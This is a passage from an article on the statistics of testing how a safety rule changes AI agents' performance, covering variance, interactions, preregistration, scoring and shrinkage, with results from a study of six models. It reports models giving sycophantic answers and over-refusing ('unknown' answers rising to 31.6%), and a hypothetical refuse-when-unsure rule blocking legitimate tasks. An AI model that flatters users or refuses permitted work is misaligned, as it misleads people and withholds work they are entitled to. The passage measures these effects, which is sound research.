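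The noise in a cell follows from the success rates. Let p0 be the chance of success without the rule and p1 the chance with it. A single yes-or-no result has variance p(1 − p), and the mean of R independent runs has that variance divided by R. The variances of the two arms add up when the operator subtracts one mean from the other, so the variance of the estimated effect is

[p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / R

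If both rates are 0.5 and there are 5 runs per arm, the variance of the estimated difference is 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the standard error is √0.1 ≈ 0.32. The 95% interval extends about 62 percentage points either side of the estimate. With 200 runs per arm, the standard error is √(0.5/200) = 0.05 and the interval extends about 10 points either side.

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs are enough to compare configurations reliably. Five yes-or-no results are still too few to establish what a rule does to one agent on one task, but they can contribute to a useful average. Over 200 tasks with five runs per arm, run-to-run noise adds a standard error of only √(0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.2 points to one agent's average effect. The repeats also make it possible to separate w_ij from chance. With one run per arm, an unusual response by one agent to one task can't be distinguished from chance.

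### Why interactions need more runs

A test that is large enough to find the average effect is often far too small to show whether the effect differs between groups. Suppose half of N runs have the rule, and each arm contains equal numbers of runs from two groups of tasks. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single result. The average effect compares two means of N/2 runs each, so its standard error is

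√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

The interaction compares the two group effects, so it involves four means of N/4 runs each, and its standard error is

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is only a quarter of the same ratio for the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the operator needs 4² = 16 times as many runs to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect.

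An effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With success rates near 50%, detecting a 10-point average effect takes about 784 independent runs. If the effect is 12.5 points in one group and 7.5 in the other, detecting the 5-point difference takes about 12,500 runs.

The statistician Andrew Gelman made this argument in a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. He adds that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has about a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction, and that the estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large. An operator with an underpowered test would therefore miss most real differences between groups and overestimate the few it found.

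The figure of 16 holds only if the interaction is half the size of the average effect, and several readers of the post objected that there was no general reason to expect this. Gelman's follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), works through other cases. If the effects in the two groups are 30 and 10, the interaction equals the average effect and needs 4 times the sample. If they are 40 and 0, it needs no larger a sample than the average effect does. The statistics blog Data Colada uses a study of one group as the baseline instead. If 100 people are enough to detect an effect there, and the effect is 70% smaller in a second group, detecting the difference takes 800 people.

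Differences between AI models may be larger than Gelman assumed. In the GAP benchmark, the safety paragraph made the six models safer by 28 points on average, and the gains of GPT-5.2 and Claude differed by 27 points. But those two models had the largest and smallest gains, and an operator could not have been sure of picking them in advance. If the operator has no earlier data, a factor of 16 is a sensible basis for planning.

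The test needs even more runs when one group is small. If audits make up 10% of the test, as in the example from the first section, the variance of the estimated interaction is about 2.8 times what it would be with equal groups. The operator can avoid this increase by testing as many audits as routine tasks and then weighting each group's effect by its real share of the work.

### Six models in four software setups

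*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is one of the largest crossed experiments on AI safety scores. It tests changes to the software around a model, called a scaffold, rather than a safety rule. It is still useful here because it tested the same changes on several models with the same questions, and found that the average hid effects in opposite directions.

The models were the February 2026 versions of DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Each answered 2,617 test cases directly and through three kinds of software. In ReAct, the model could reason and call simple tools for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent setup, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers.

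The cases came from four benchmarks covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusals of safe and unsafe requests (XSTest and OR-Bench), and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it. The full grid had 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. An operator that tests agents through an outside provider should therefore record which model answered each request.

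Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of the models' direct responses were safe. The rate was 0.8 percentage points lower with both ReAct and the multi-agent setup, and 7.3 points lower with map-reduce (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). On this mix of questions, map-reduce caused about one more unsafe response in every 14.

On sycophancy, the pooled result for map-reduce was close to zero. This table gives the share of answers that were not sycophantic:

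| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

On the same questions, the changes for Llama 4 and Opus differ by 35.6 points. This interaction does not depend on the choice of scale, because one model improved and the other got worse. Each rate comes from about 500 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain changes this large.

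The cause is less clear. When map-reduce split up a question, the parts sometimes repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinion. This happened in 50% of Opus's cases and 26% of Llama 4's, and Opus was much more sycophantic when it happened. However, the software determined which cases had the repetition, so comparing them with the rest can't establish that the repetition caused the sycophancy.

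#### How much the answer format contributed

Much of the 7.3-point loss may be due to the format of the questions. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark are all multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. In a sample of 150 questions, half had options, but only 8 of the 423 prompts for their parts included any. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Opus recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none.

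In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 ranked first in multiple-choice form and Opus ranked first in open-ended form. A program read the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect differences in both the answers and the scoring.

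A safety rule could cause a similar problem. If it tells agents to explain every refusal, answers in the arm with the rule become longer and less uniform, and a scoring method that worked well on short answers may score them incorrectly.

#### Variance shares and reliability

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in safe and unsafe answers each factor explained. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1%, the choice of model for 1.5% and the choice of software for 0.5%. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 1.9%, between software and benchmark for 1.5%, and between model and software for 0.5%. Most of the rest, 77.6% of the total, was variation among answers from the same model using the same software on the same benchmark.

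A setup can have a sizable effect while accounting for only a small share of the variance. The pooled safe rates in the four setups were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. The variance of these rates is about 0.0009, while the variance of single yes-or-no answers is about 0.19. Setup therefore accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance, even though the least safe setup produced about one more unsafe answer in 14 than the safest.

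To see whether one overall safety score would be meaningful, Gringras estimated a reliability coefficient. It is 1 if the differences between models' average scores would stay the same with other benchmarks and software, and 0 if those differences reflect only the benchmarks and software the tester chose. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Gringras therefore argues against using a single score to approve or reject a model. The interval is too wide to show whether such a score would be nearly useless or quite good.

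#### The part closest to a safety rule

In a follow-up with 14,400 responses, Gringras varied the strength of the instruction to check for bias or misconceptions. The mild, moderate and aggressive versions used the same number of model calls, so the length of the process could not explain differences between them.

On BBQ, Mistral's accuracy was 88.7% when it answered directly, 89.3% with the mild instructions, 78.7% with the moderate ones and 66.7% with the aggressive ones. Under the same conditions, Llama 4 scored 92.0%, 93.0%, 92.0% and 87.7%. Testing only the moderate instructions would have shown a 10-point drop for Mistral and no change for Llama 4. But the aggressive instructions lowered every model's accuracy, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral.

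Most of the damage was on questions whose text contained the answer. On these, the six models answered "unknown" 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%, which resembles over-refusal. On TruthfulQA, aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's accuracy, by 0.4 points for Opus and 18.7 for Llama 4. Gringras reports no significance tests for these results and used one set of prompts for each strength. The results suggest that the strength of an instruction matters more to some models than to others, but they can't show how much the effect would vary between paraphrases of equal strength.

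### Thousands of runs but only six agents

An operator learns less about tasks in general from two runs on the same task than from two runs on different tasks, because runs on the same task share whatever is peculiar to it. Similarly, two runs by the same agent provide less information about agents in general than runs by two different agents. Statisticians call this clustering, and an analysis that ignores it can give the wrong margin of error.

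Using the same tasks in each arm makes a comparison more precise. Gringras's 95% interval for the effect of ReAct, which accounts for the shared questions, runs from −1.2 to −0.2 points. Treating all the responses as independent would widen it to −1.7 to +0.2, leaving open whether ReAct had any effect. By contrast, an analyst who counts repeated runs of the same task within an arm as new tasks will be overconfident about tasks the agents have not attempted.

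The right calculation depends on what the operator wants to claim. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent, and the two have different margins of error. Operators face a similar choice about agents. An operator that runs only six agents can limit its claim to those six, but one that will adopt new models every few months needs to generalise to agents it hasn't tested.

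The published interval for the map-reduce result, −8.1 to −6.4 points, describes how the estimate would vary with other questions but the same six models. A claim about models in general has to rest on six effects: −15.5, −15.1, −6.9, −6.1, +0.8 and +0.9 points. Their mean is −7.0 and their standard deviation is 7.2, so the standard error is 7.2/√6 ≈ 3.0. With only six values, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the mean, from about −14.6 to +0.6. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that map-reduce lowered the average score of these six models, but weak evidence about its average effect on untested models. Even the wider interval assumes that the six are a random sample of models, which they are not.

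With I agents, J tasks and R runs per arm in each cell, the variance of the average effect is roughly

σ_u²/I + σ_v²/J + σ_w²/(I × J) + [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)]/(I × J × R)

where σ_u, σ_v and σ_w are the standard deviations of the interaction terms u_i, v_j and w_ij. More runs per cell shrink only the last part. Suppose the effect varies between agents with a standard deviation of 7 points and between tasks with one of 20, w_ij is negligible and success rates are near 50%. Six agents, 100 tasks and five runs per arm make 6,000 runs and give a standard error of 3.7 points. Ten times as many runs per cell, or 60,000 in total, would reduce it only to 3.5. Using 24 agents with five runs per arm would take 24,000 runs and reduce it to 2.5.

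Agents that share a model or a developer may also respond alike, so the effective number of agents can be lower than the number tested. Wiedmann and colleagues released more than 18,000 agent runs, but the three models in their main experiment are different sizes of Qwen3.5. One of the three models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested is a retrained version of another.

### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

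A crossed test produces so many comparisons that some will look striking by chance. Preregistration limits this problem. Before collecting data, the operator publishes or locks away a plan that names the agents, tasks, wordings, number of runs, main outcome, groups of interest and reasons for excluding a run. The plan should also state how the analysis will correct for the number of comparisons.

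Some of the predictions Gringras registered were wrong. One was that the critic in the multi-agent setup would make models refuse more safe requests, but the rate barely changed, from 30.9% to 32.0%. Another was that none of the software would affect TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered accuracy by 19 points. Registering the predictions made it harder to present either result as expected.

The study also departed from its plan. The questions Gringras first registered to test sycophancy turned out to measure factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras added new ones and kept the old ones as a control. Gringras added Mistral late and changed the main statistical model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* lists these changes. Gringras also repeated the main analysis under 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, while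 the result for ReAct was significant in only 12.

Preregistration doesn't prevent errors in the data or the scoring. An early account of the same study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a gap of 16.2 points between open-ended and multiple-choice scores on BBQ, but the October version reports 4.8. The early account also presented a reliability estimate of 0.000 as proof that no overall score could be reliable, but that estimate is 0.251 in the October version.

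### Scoring without knowing the arm

A human or AI judge may score runs differently if it knows which ones had the rule. Blinded scoring hides this information. Gringras removed traces of the software and the model's identity from responses before an AI judge saw them. For a safety rule, the operator would have to remove sentences such as "my instructions tell me to refuse when unsure". If the rule changes the style of the answers, blinding can only be partial, because the judge may still guess which runs had the rule.

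AI judges scored 19.3% of the responses in the main study, all from the refusal benchmark. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 94.7% of the sampled labels that Gringras could compare. In an earlier draft, Gringras instead detected refusals by searching for keywords, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the keyword search showed a 14.2-point fall in one of DeepSeek's scores, while the AI judge found a 3.6-point rise.

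Even simple scoring programs can go wrong. In a side experiment, a program that looked for a single capital letter mistook the word "I" for an answer choice. Agents that wrote full sentences lost marks, and two software packages seemed to differ by 48 points. The gap fell to 15 points after Gringras fixed the error. Varying the statistical analysis had not exposed the bug, and Gringras found it only by reading the raw answers next to their scores. An operator should check a sample of answers this way for every agent in both arms.

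The plan should also specify how to treat answers that the scoring program can't read. Gringras found that ReAct lowered Gemini's score on the multiple-choice questions by 1.6 points if these answers were counted as failures, but raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out. Counting them as failures keeps every run in the comparison, which matters if the rule makes answers harder to read.

### Showing that a rule makes little difference

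An operator may want to show that a rule does no meaningful harm to legitimate work. A result that is not statistically significant can't establish this, because the test may have been too small to detect the harm.

In an equivalence test, the operator first chooses a margin, which is the largest effect they would regard as unimportant. They then test whether the effect is above the lower limit and below the upper one by calculating a 90% interval and checking whether all of it falls inside the margin. Gringras chose a margin of 2 points in either direction before collecting data. The 90% interval for ReAct was −1.19 to −0.30, so its effect was statistically significant but too small to matter by that standard.

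A setup can pass the equivalence test on average without passing it on every benchmark. The multi-agent setup also passed overall, with an effect of −0.8 points, but its effect was −7.6 points on BBQ and +4.1 on TruthfulQA. Across the three setups and four benchmarks, only 4 of the 12 effects passed.

An operator that wants this assurance for a particular group needs many runs from that group. If the rule has no effect and success rates are near 50%, an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin takes about 21,000 independent runs in each group. At success rates near 95%, it takes about 4,000. Most operators will have to accept a wider margin for small groups or reserve the test for the few types of work where unnoticed harm would be most serious.

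## Estimating effects for groups named in advance

The operator should state in the preregistered plan which kinds of work it expects its rule to hurt. It might predict that the instruction to refuse when unsure will hurt security audits more than routine coding, and register that comparison as its main one. After the test, the operator estimates the effect in each group, tests whether the effects differ, corrects for the number of comparisons and pulls the noisiest estimates towards the average.

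The prediction should include a direction. In *Current misconception 3*, an article about subgroups in medical trials, Peto (2011) gives extra weight to a single planned comparison whose direction the researchers predicted. For example, doctors expected clot-dissolving drugs to work better the sooner a patient received them after a heart attack, so some trials planned to compare patients by hours since their first symptoms. Peto warns that a plan with several groups as secondary outcomes can still produce seriously wrong answers, so naming 40 groups in advance does not make all 40 results reliable.

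Some features, such as an agent's success rate without the rule, are numbers rather than categories. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of medical studies that pool individual patients' data, advises against dividing such features into bands. Banding discards the differences within each band, and the result can depend on where the analyst sets the boundaries. The operator can instead estimate how the rule's effect changes as the success rate without the rule rises, but needs to measure that rate in runs separate from those used to estimate the effect. If the same runs are used for both, an agent that was lucky in the runs without the rule will seem to have a high success rate there and to do worse under the rule.

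### Testing the difference between groups

In a crossed test, each task has its own estimated effect. The group effect is the mean of these estimates, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the estimates for 25 audits have a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error for audits is 50/√25 = 10 points.

Analysts often compare two groups by checking which effects are statistically significant. Gelman explains the mistake in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment has an estimated effect of 25 and another has 10, both with a standard error of 10. The effect of 25 has a p-value of 1.2%, meaning that chance would produce a result this far from zero 1.2% of the time if the true effect were zero. The effect of 10 is no larger than its standard error,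 so it isn't significant. But the difference between the two is 15, and its standard error is

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1

If a rule appeared to reduce performance by 25 points on audits and 10 points on legal work, the difference would be only 1.1 times its standard error. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the operator would have little evidence that the rule harms audits more.

The same shortcut can also miss a real difference. Suppose a rule seems to add 12 points in one group and subtract 12 in another, each with a standard error of 8. Neither effect is significant, but the difference of 24 points is 2.1 times its standard error of 11.3, with a p-value of about 3%.

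This formula assumes the two estimates are independent. If two groups of agents attempt the same tasks, the analyst should instead subtract one group's effect from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error from those differences.

With more than two groups, the analyst can use a single test to check whether the effects differ at all. For each group, the analyst finds the difference between its effect and the weighted average effect, divides by the group's standard error and squares the result. The test statistic is the sum of these squares. With eight groups and equal true effects, it averages about 7 and exceeds 14.1 only 5% of the time. This calculation relies on approximations that can fail in small samples. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (Guo, Lee and Toulis, 2025) avoids these approximations by using the random assignment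 itself. Its basic test compares how well two models predict the results, one with the arm as an input and one without, then repeats the comparison with reshuffled arms. If the real arms improve the predictions more than almost all of the reshuffled ones, the analyst concludes that the treatment had some effect. A variant tests whether the effect varies, but it does not measure how large the variation is.

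### Star signs and other false findings

In ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments, 804 of 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin died of vascular causes within about a month, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 assigned to a placebo. To show how unreliable subgroup results are, the researchers divided the patients by star sign. According to Peto, they combined the least promising of the 12 signs, Gemini and Libra. Aspirin appeared useless for patients born under those two signs, but seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns.

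An interaction test would not have shown that this result was a fluke. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for people born under Gemini or Libra and to lower them by 28% for people born under the other signs, with standard errors of 13 and 5 points. The gap of 37 points is 2.7 times its standard error, so its p-value is about 0.008. That would be impressive if someone had predicted the gap, but 12 signs make 66 possible pairs, and the researchers chose this pair after seeing the results. Multiplying 0.008 by 66 to correct for that choice gives about 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference.

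An operator with five models and eight types of task has 40 groups. If the rule has no effect in any of them and the operator tests each at the 5% level, it should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

A rule that helps every group can also appear to hurt some of them. If it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in each of ten groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points, there is an 82% chance that at least one estimate will be negative.

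Acting on such a result can do lasting damage. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of 585 patients, only 179 of them women. The trial suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this purpose only in men, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998. An operator could make a similar mistake by exempting one type of task from a rule that was protecting it.

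### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The operator checks for harm by testing whether the rule's effect in each group is below zero. To justify a different rule for one group, it tests the interaction, which is whether the effect in that group differs from the effect in the others. In both cases it should adjust for the number of tests it has run, counting each outcome separately, so ten groups and three outcomes make 30 tests.

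The table shows three common corrections applied at the 5% level to an invented test with ten groups. It omits five groups, all of which have p-values above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
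| 5 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |

Bonferroni divides 0.05 by 10, the number of tests, and applies that limit to every group, so it flags only one group here. Holm divides 0.05 by 10 for the smallest p-value, by 9 for the next and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit, so it flags two. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, and Holm never flags fewer groups than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

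Benjamini-Hochberg sets each group's limit by multiplying 0.05 by the group's rank and dividing by the number of tests. It flags every group down to the lowest row of the table that passes. Here it flags four groups, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. The method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups at or below 5%, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

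A strict correction can be a poor choice when the operator is looking for harm. Suppose a rule harms 4 of 40 groups, and a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting each harm. Without correction, the operator would find 3.2 of the harmed groups on average and raise 1.8 false alarms. With Bonferroni, the chance of detecting each harm falls to about 33%, so the operator would find only 1.3 of the harmed groups, with almost no false alarms. The correction avoids about 1.8 false alarms but misses about 1.9 more harms, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least about as bad as a miss.

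For most operators, a false alarm does much less harm than a missed effect, because they can check a flagged group by running more tasks, while a missed group keeps losing legitimate work. Benjamini-Hochberg with a looser limit, such as a 20% share of false alarms among the flagged groups, is therefore a better first screen. The operator can then retest the flagged groups with fresh runs and apply Holm to those groups before changing any policy. A group that the screen does not flag still has to pass an equivalence test before the operator can call the rule safe for it.

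Companies with long records of A/B tests can also use the method in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), which estimates the distribution of effects from at least 200 past tests and uses it to limit false discoveries. The method treats every measured outcome as a draw from that one distribution. An operator that has tested only a few safety rules has no such record, and results from tests of button colours or prices would be a poor substitute.

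### Judging whether a difference is credible

A p-value is only part of the evidence that a difference between groups is real. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, present a checklist known as ICEMAN. They collected 36 possible criteria from 150 publications, chose among them with a panel of experts and tried out drafts on 17 potential users. For a single trial, the checklist has five main questions:

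- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did the researchers test only a few features, or allow for the number they tested?
- If the feature is a number, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

Each question has four possible answers, from "definitely" reducing credibility to "definitely" increasing it. The answers about the interaction test depend on p-value thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The user then rates overall credibility as very low, low, moderate or high. These ratings correspond roughly to a probability that the difference exists of below 25%, 25% to 50%, 51% to 75% and above 75%, respectively.

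The star-sign result meets two of the three p-value thresholds, but nobody predicted it, little earlier evidence supported it, and it came from testing many groups. A larger loss on security audits would be more credible at the same p-value if the operator had predicted it and tested few other groups. The earlier evidence would still be weak, since it consists largely of anecdotes about blocked work.

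ICEMAN's thresholds are arbitrary, and the experts disagreed about them. Nobody knows how well the ratings predict which differences are real, because researchers very rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. Other checklists include a set of ten criteria from 2012, which produces no final score, so readers have to make the overall judgment themselves. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* applies these criteria alongside other tools.

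A new test is better evidence than any checklist, and even a credible finding can fail when retested. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes two cases in which researchers pooled several trials and then ran another. Pooled results for the clot-dissolving drug alteplase suggested that it worked between 3 and 4.5 hours after a stroke, and the new trial confirmed this. Pooled results from five trials of glyceryl trinitrate suggested a benefit within 6 hours, but a later trial that treated patients before they reached hospital found no benefit. Such trials take years. An operator can rerun a few hundred agent tasks far more quickly, and so has less excuse for acting on a single result.

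### Shrinking noisy estimates

The worst result among many groups usually exaggerates the harm, because random error has often pushed that estimate down. If a rule helps all 40 groups by exactly 10 points and each estimate has a standard error of 10, the lowest estimate will average about −12.

Shrinkage reduces this error by pulling each estimate towards the overall average, and it pulls noisy estimates harder. Let d be a group's measured effect, s its standard error, τ the average effect and ω the standard deviation of the true group effects around that average. The shrunken estimate is

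w × d + (1 − w) × τ, where w = ω²/(ω² + s²)

Suppose the average effect is +10, the true group effects have a standard deviation of 5 and audits measure −10. If the standard error for audits is 10, then w = 25/125 = 0.2, and the estimate is

0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = +6

If the standard error is 3, then w = 25/34 ≈ 0.74, and the estimate is about −4.7. The raw result was −10 in both cases, but the two cases lead to opposite conclusions. If the true group effects follow a normal distribution, the chance that the rule hurts audits is about 9% in the noisy case and 97% in the precise one.

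When all groups have the same true effect, ω and w are both zero and the estimate for every group is the overall average. Peto recommends reading the star-sign results this way, using the trial's overall proportional benefit as the guide for every sign.

The operator has to estimate ω from the spread of the measured effects, which is partly noise. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 11.2 points and every standard error is 10, then ω² ≈ 11.2² − 10² ≈ 25, so ω ≈ 5. With only a few groups, this estimate is rough and one bad measurement can ruin it. If a logging error outside the audit group raised the estimate of ω from 5 to 15, the noisy audit result would shrink to −3.8 instead of +6.

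In *Robust Estimation of Prior Parameters in Normal-Normal Empirical Bayes*, Burson and Kessler (2026) found this problem in A/B tests at Amazon. In a simulation with 1,000 tests, replacing five results with extreme values raised the usual estimate of ω² more than tenfold. For one metric in Amazon's real tests, the estimate of ω ranged from 0.016 to 0.900 across half-year periods. Their method keeps every test but gives less weight to any result more than 15 standard deviations from the model's prediction. This narrowed the range to between 0.016 and 0.026.

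That cut-off suits a company with thousands of tests. With 40 groups and equal standard errors, no group can be more than √40 ≈ 6.3 standard deviations from the average under the usual fit, because an extreme group inflates the estimated spread. The recommended cut-off would therefore change nothing. An operator with so few groups needs a lower one, and should also calculate the results with and without the most extreme group.

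### When a group really is an outlier

Shrinkage improves the average accuracy of the estimates, but it can make some of them worse. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, warn that such methods "may also fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals". *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that a classic form of shrinkage does much worse than the raw estimates for cases far from most of the others. This is a serious objection for an operator trying to find the groups a rule has harmed, since those groups may be the unusual ones.

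The precise audit result illustrates the danger. It lies 20 points below the average. If the model were right, measured effects with that standard error would have a standard deviation of √(25 + 9) ≈ 5.8 points, and fewer than one group in 1,000 would be that far from the average. The audits probably come from a different distribution than the other groups, so the estimate of −4.7 may well understate the harm.

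Some methods limit how far an unusual estimate can move. In the 1970s the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris proposed a rule that shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate by more than a fixed number of standard errors. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use a model with heavier tails, meaning that it treats extreme effects as less surprising. For each group, they replace ω² in the formula for w with

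[(d − τ)² + ω²]/4

The further a result is from the average, the larger this term becomes and the less the estimate shrinks. The table shows each method applied to the audit example.

| Method | −10 with a standard error of 10 | −10 with a standard error of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | −10 | −10 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | +6 | −4.7 |
| Movement limited to one standard error | 0 | −7 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | −0.3 | −8.4 |

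Mudd and colleagues checked their method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. Measured against the repeats, the average error was 12% lower with ordinary shrinkage than with the raw estimates, and 21% lower with the hybrid method. However, ordinary shrinkage did better in simulations where the true effects followed a normal distribution. The hybrid method also leaves more noise in an extreme but imprecise result, as the first column shows, though this is often acceptable when searching for harm.

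An operator can also shrink each group towards a better target than the overall average. If earlier rules have usually hurt security work, the operator might predict an effect of −5 for audits. With the same ω of 5 and a standard error of 10, the measured −10 would then shrink to

0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−5) = −6

Here the prediction accounts for most of the answer, so the operator should make it before the test, from other data.

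*Learning Across Experiments and Time* (Li, 2025) presents a method that automatically chooses which average to shrink each estimate towards. For each A/B test, it finds others with a similar amount and pattern of traffic, keeps those with similar predicted results as neighbours and shrinks the test's estimate towards their average. The predictions leave out the test's own result, because using it both to choose the neighbours and to calculate the estimate would count the same noise twice. In 78 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS, the method reduced the mean squared error by 27.2% compared with no shrinkage, while shrinking towards a single overall average reduced it by only 1.2%. Estimates did not improve in about one experiment in six. For AI agents, the neighbours might be groups that share a model family or a type of request, and a group with no close neighbours would gain little.

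The most direct remedy is to run more tasks in any group that looks harmed. Reducing the standard error for audits from 10 points to 3 would take about 11 times as many audits, or roughly 280 instead of 25. Ordinary estimates can become biased when the sample size depends on early results. Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026) prove in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments* that shrinkage is still valid in this case if the analyst estimates the distribution of true effects by maximum likelihood. The decision to continue depends only on results already in the data, so it adds no information about the true effect. Some other ways of calculating the shrunken estimates are not valid when the sample size depends on early results.

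The operator should therefore combine the old and new runs to calculate the shrunken estimate. It should use only the new runs for the significance test that confirms the harm, because the old runs led it to single out the group.

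## Searching for affected groups nobody named in advance

A rule can hurt kinds of work that nobody thought to list in the plan. The instruction to refuse when unsure might stop an agent from translating threats for a court or tidying a database of overdose deaths, and an operator that tests only the groups it named would not notice. The operator can't check every possible group one at a time, because ten yes-or-no features of a task make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Machine learning can search the combinations together by estimating the rule's conditional effect for each one.

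Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, argue that analysts who look only at groups registered in advance throw away valuable information. They also warn that searching for affected groups requires a larger sample than a planned comparison.

### Causal trees and forests

A causal tree groups tasks by the rule's effect on them, whereas an ordinary decision tree groups them by how likely they are to succeed. The algorithm tries every feature and cut-off point, such as "more than three files to edit", and measures the rule's effect on each side. It keeps the split with the largest difference between the two effects, then repeats this within each side until the groups are too small to divide. The final groups are called leaves.

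The algorithm picks the largest difference it can find, so that difference is usually exaggerated and would tend to be smaller on new tasks. The same is true of the worst result among many named groups.

Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, avoid this bias with "honest" estimation, which uses one sample to form the groups and another to measure the effect in each group. In their simulations, the honest confidence intervals contained the true effect at the stated rate. When choosing how to split the groups, their method also accounts for the noisy estimates that very small groups would give on the second sample.

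Honesty leaves fewer cases for finding the groups. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that honesty needs large samples, and that forests without it did better in one simulation designed to resemble a randomised trial. The operator needs honest estimates if it plans to report the effects in the leaves. If it uses the model only to rank tasks and then measures the effects on separate data, honesty in the model matters less.

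A single tree can also be badly wrong for some tasks. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) shows that estimates from shallow honest trees can fail to approach the true effect at some values of the features, however large the sample. A causal forest largely solves this problem, but it has too many trees for a person to read. It combines hundreds of them, each grown on a different random part of the data. To predict the effect on a new task, it gives the most weight to tasks that often fall into the same leaf as the new one.

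Stefan Wager and Susan Athey worked out how to calculate a confidence interval for each of a forest's predictions. Their theory covers cases with few features, and Chernozhukov and colleagues explain why many features are so much harder. If all the analyst knows is that the effect changes smoothly, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than

N^(−p/(2p + d))

where N is the number of cases, d is the number of features and p measures how smooth the effect is. With p = 1 and one feature, halving the error takes 8 times as many cases. With ten features, it takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many. Real effects may be simpler than the worst case, but the analyst can't confirm this from the predictions alone.

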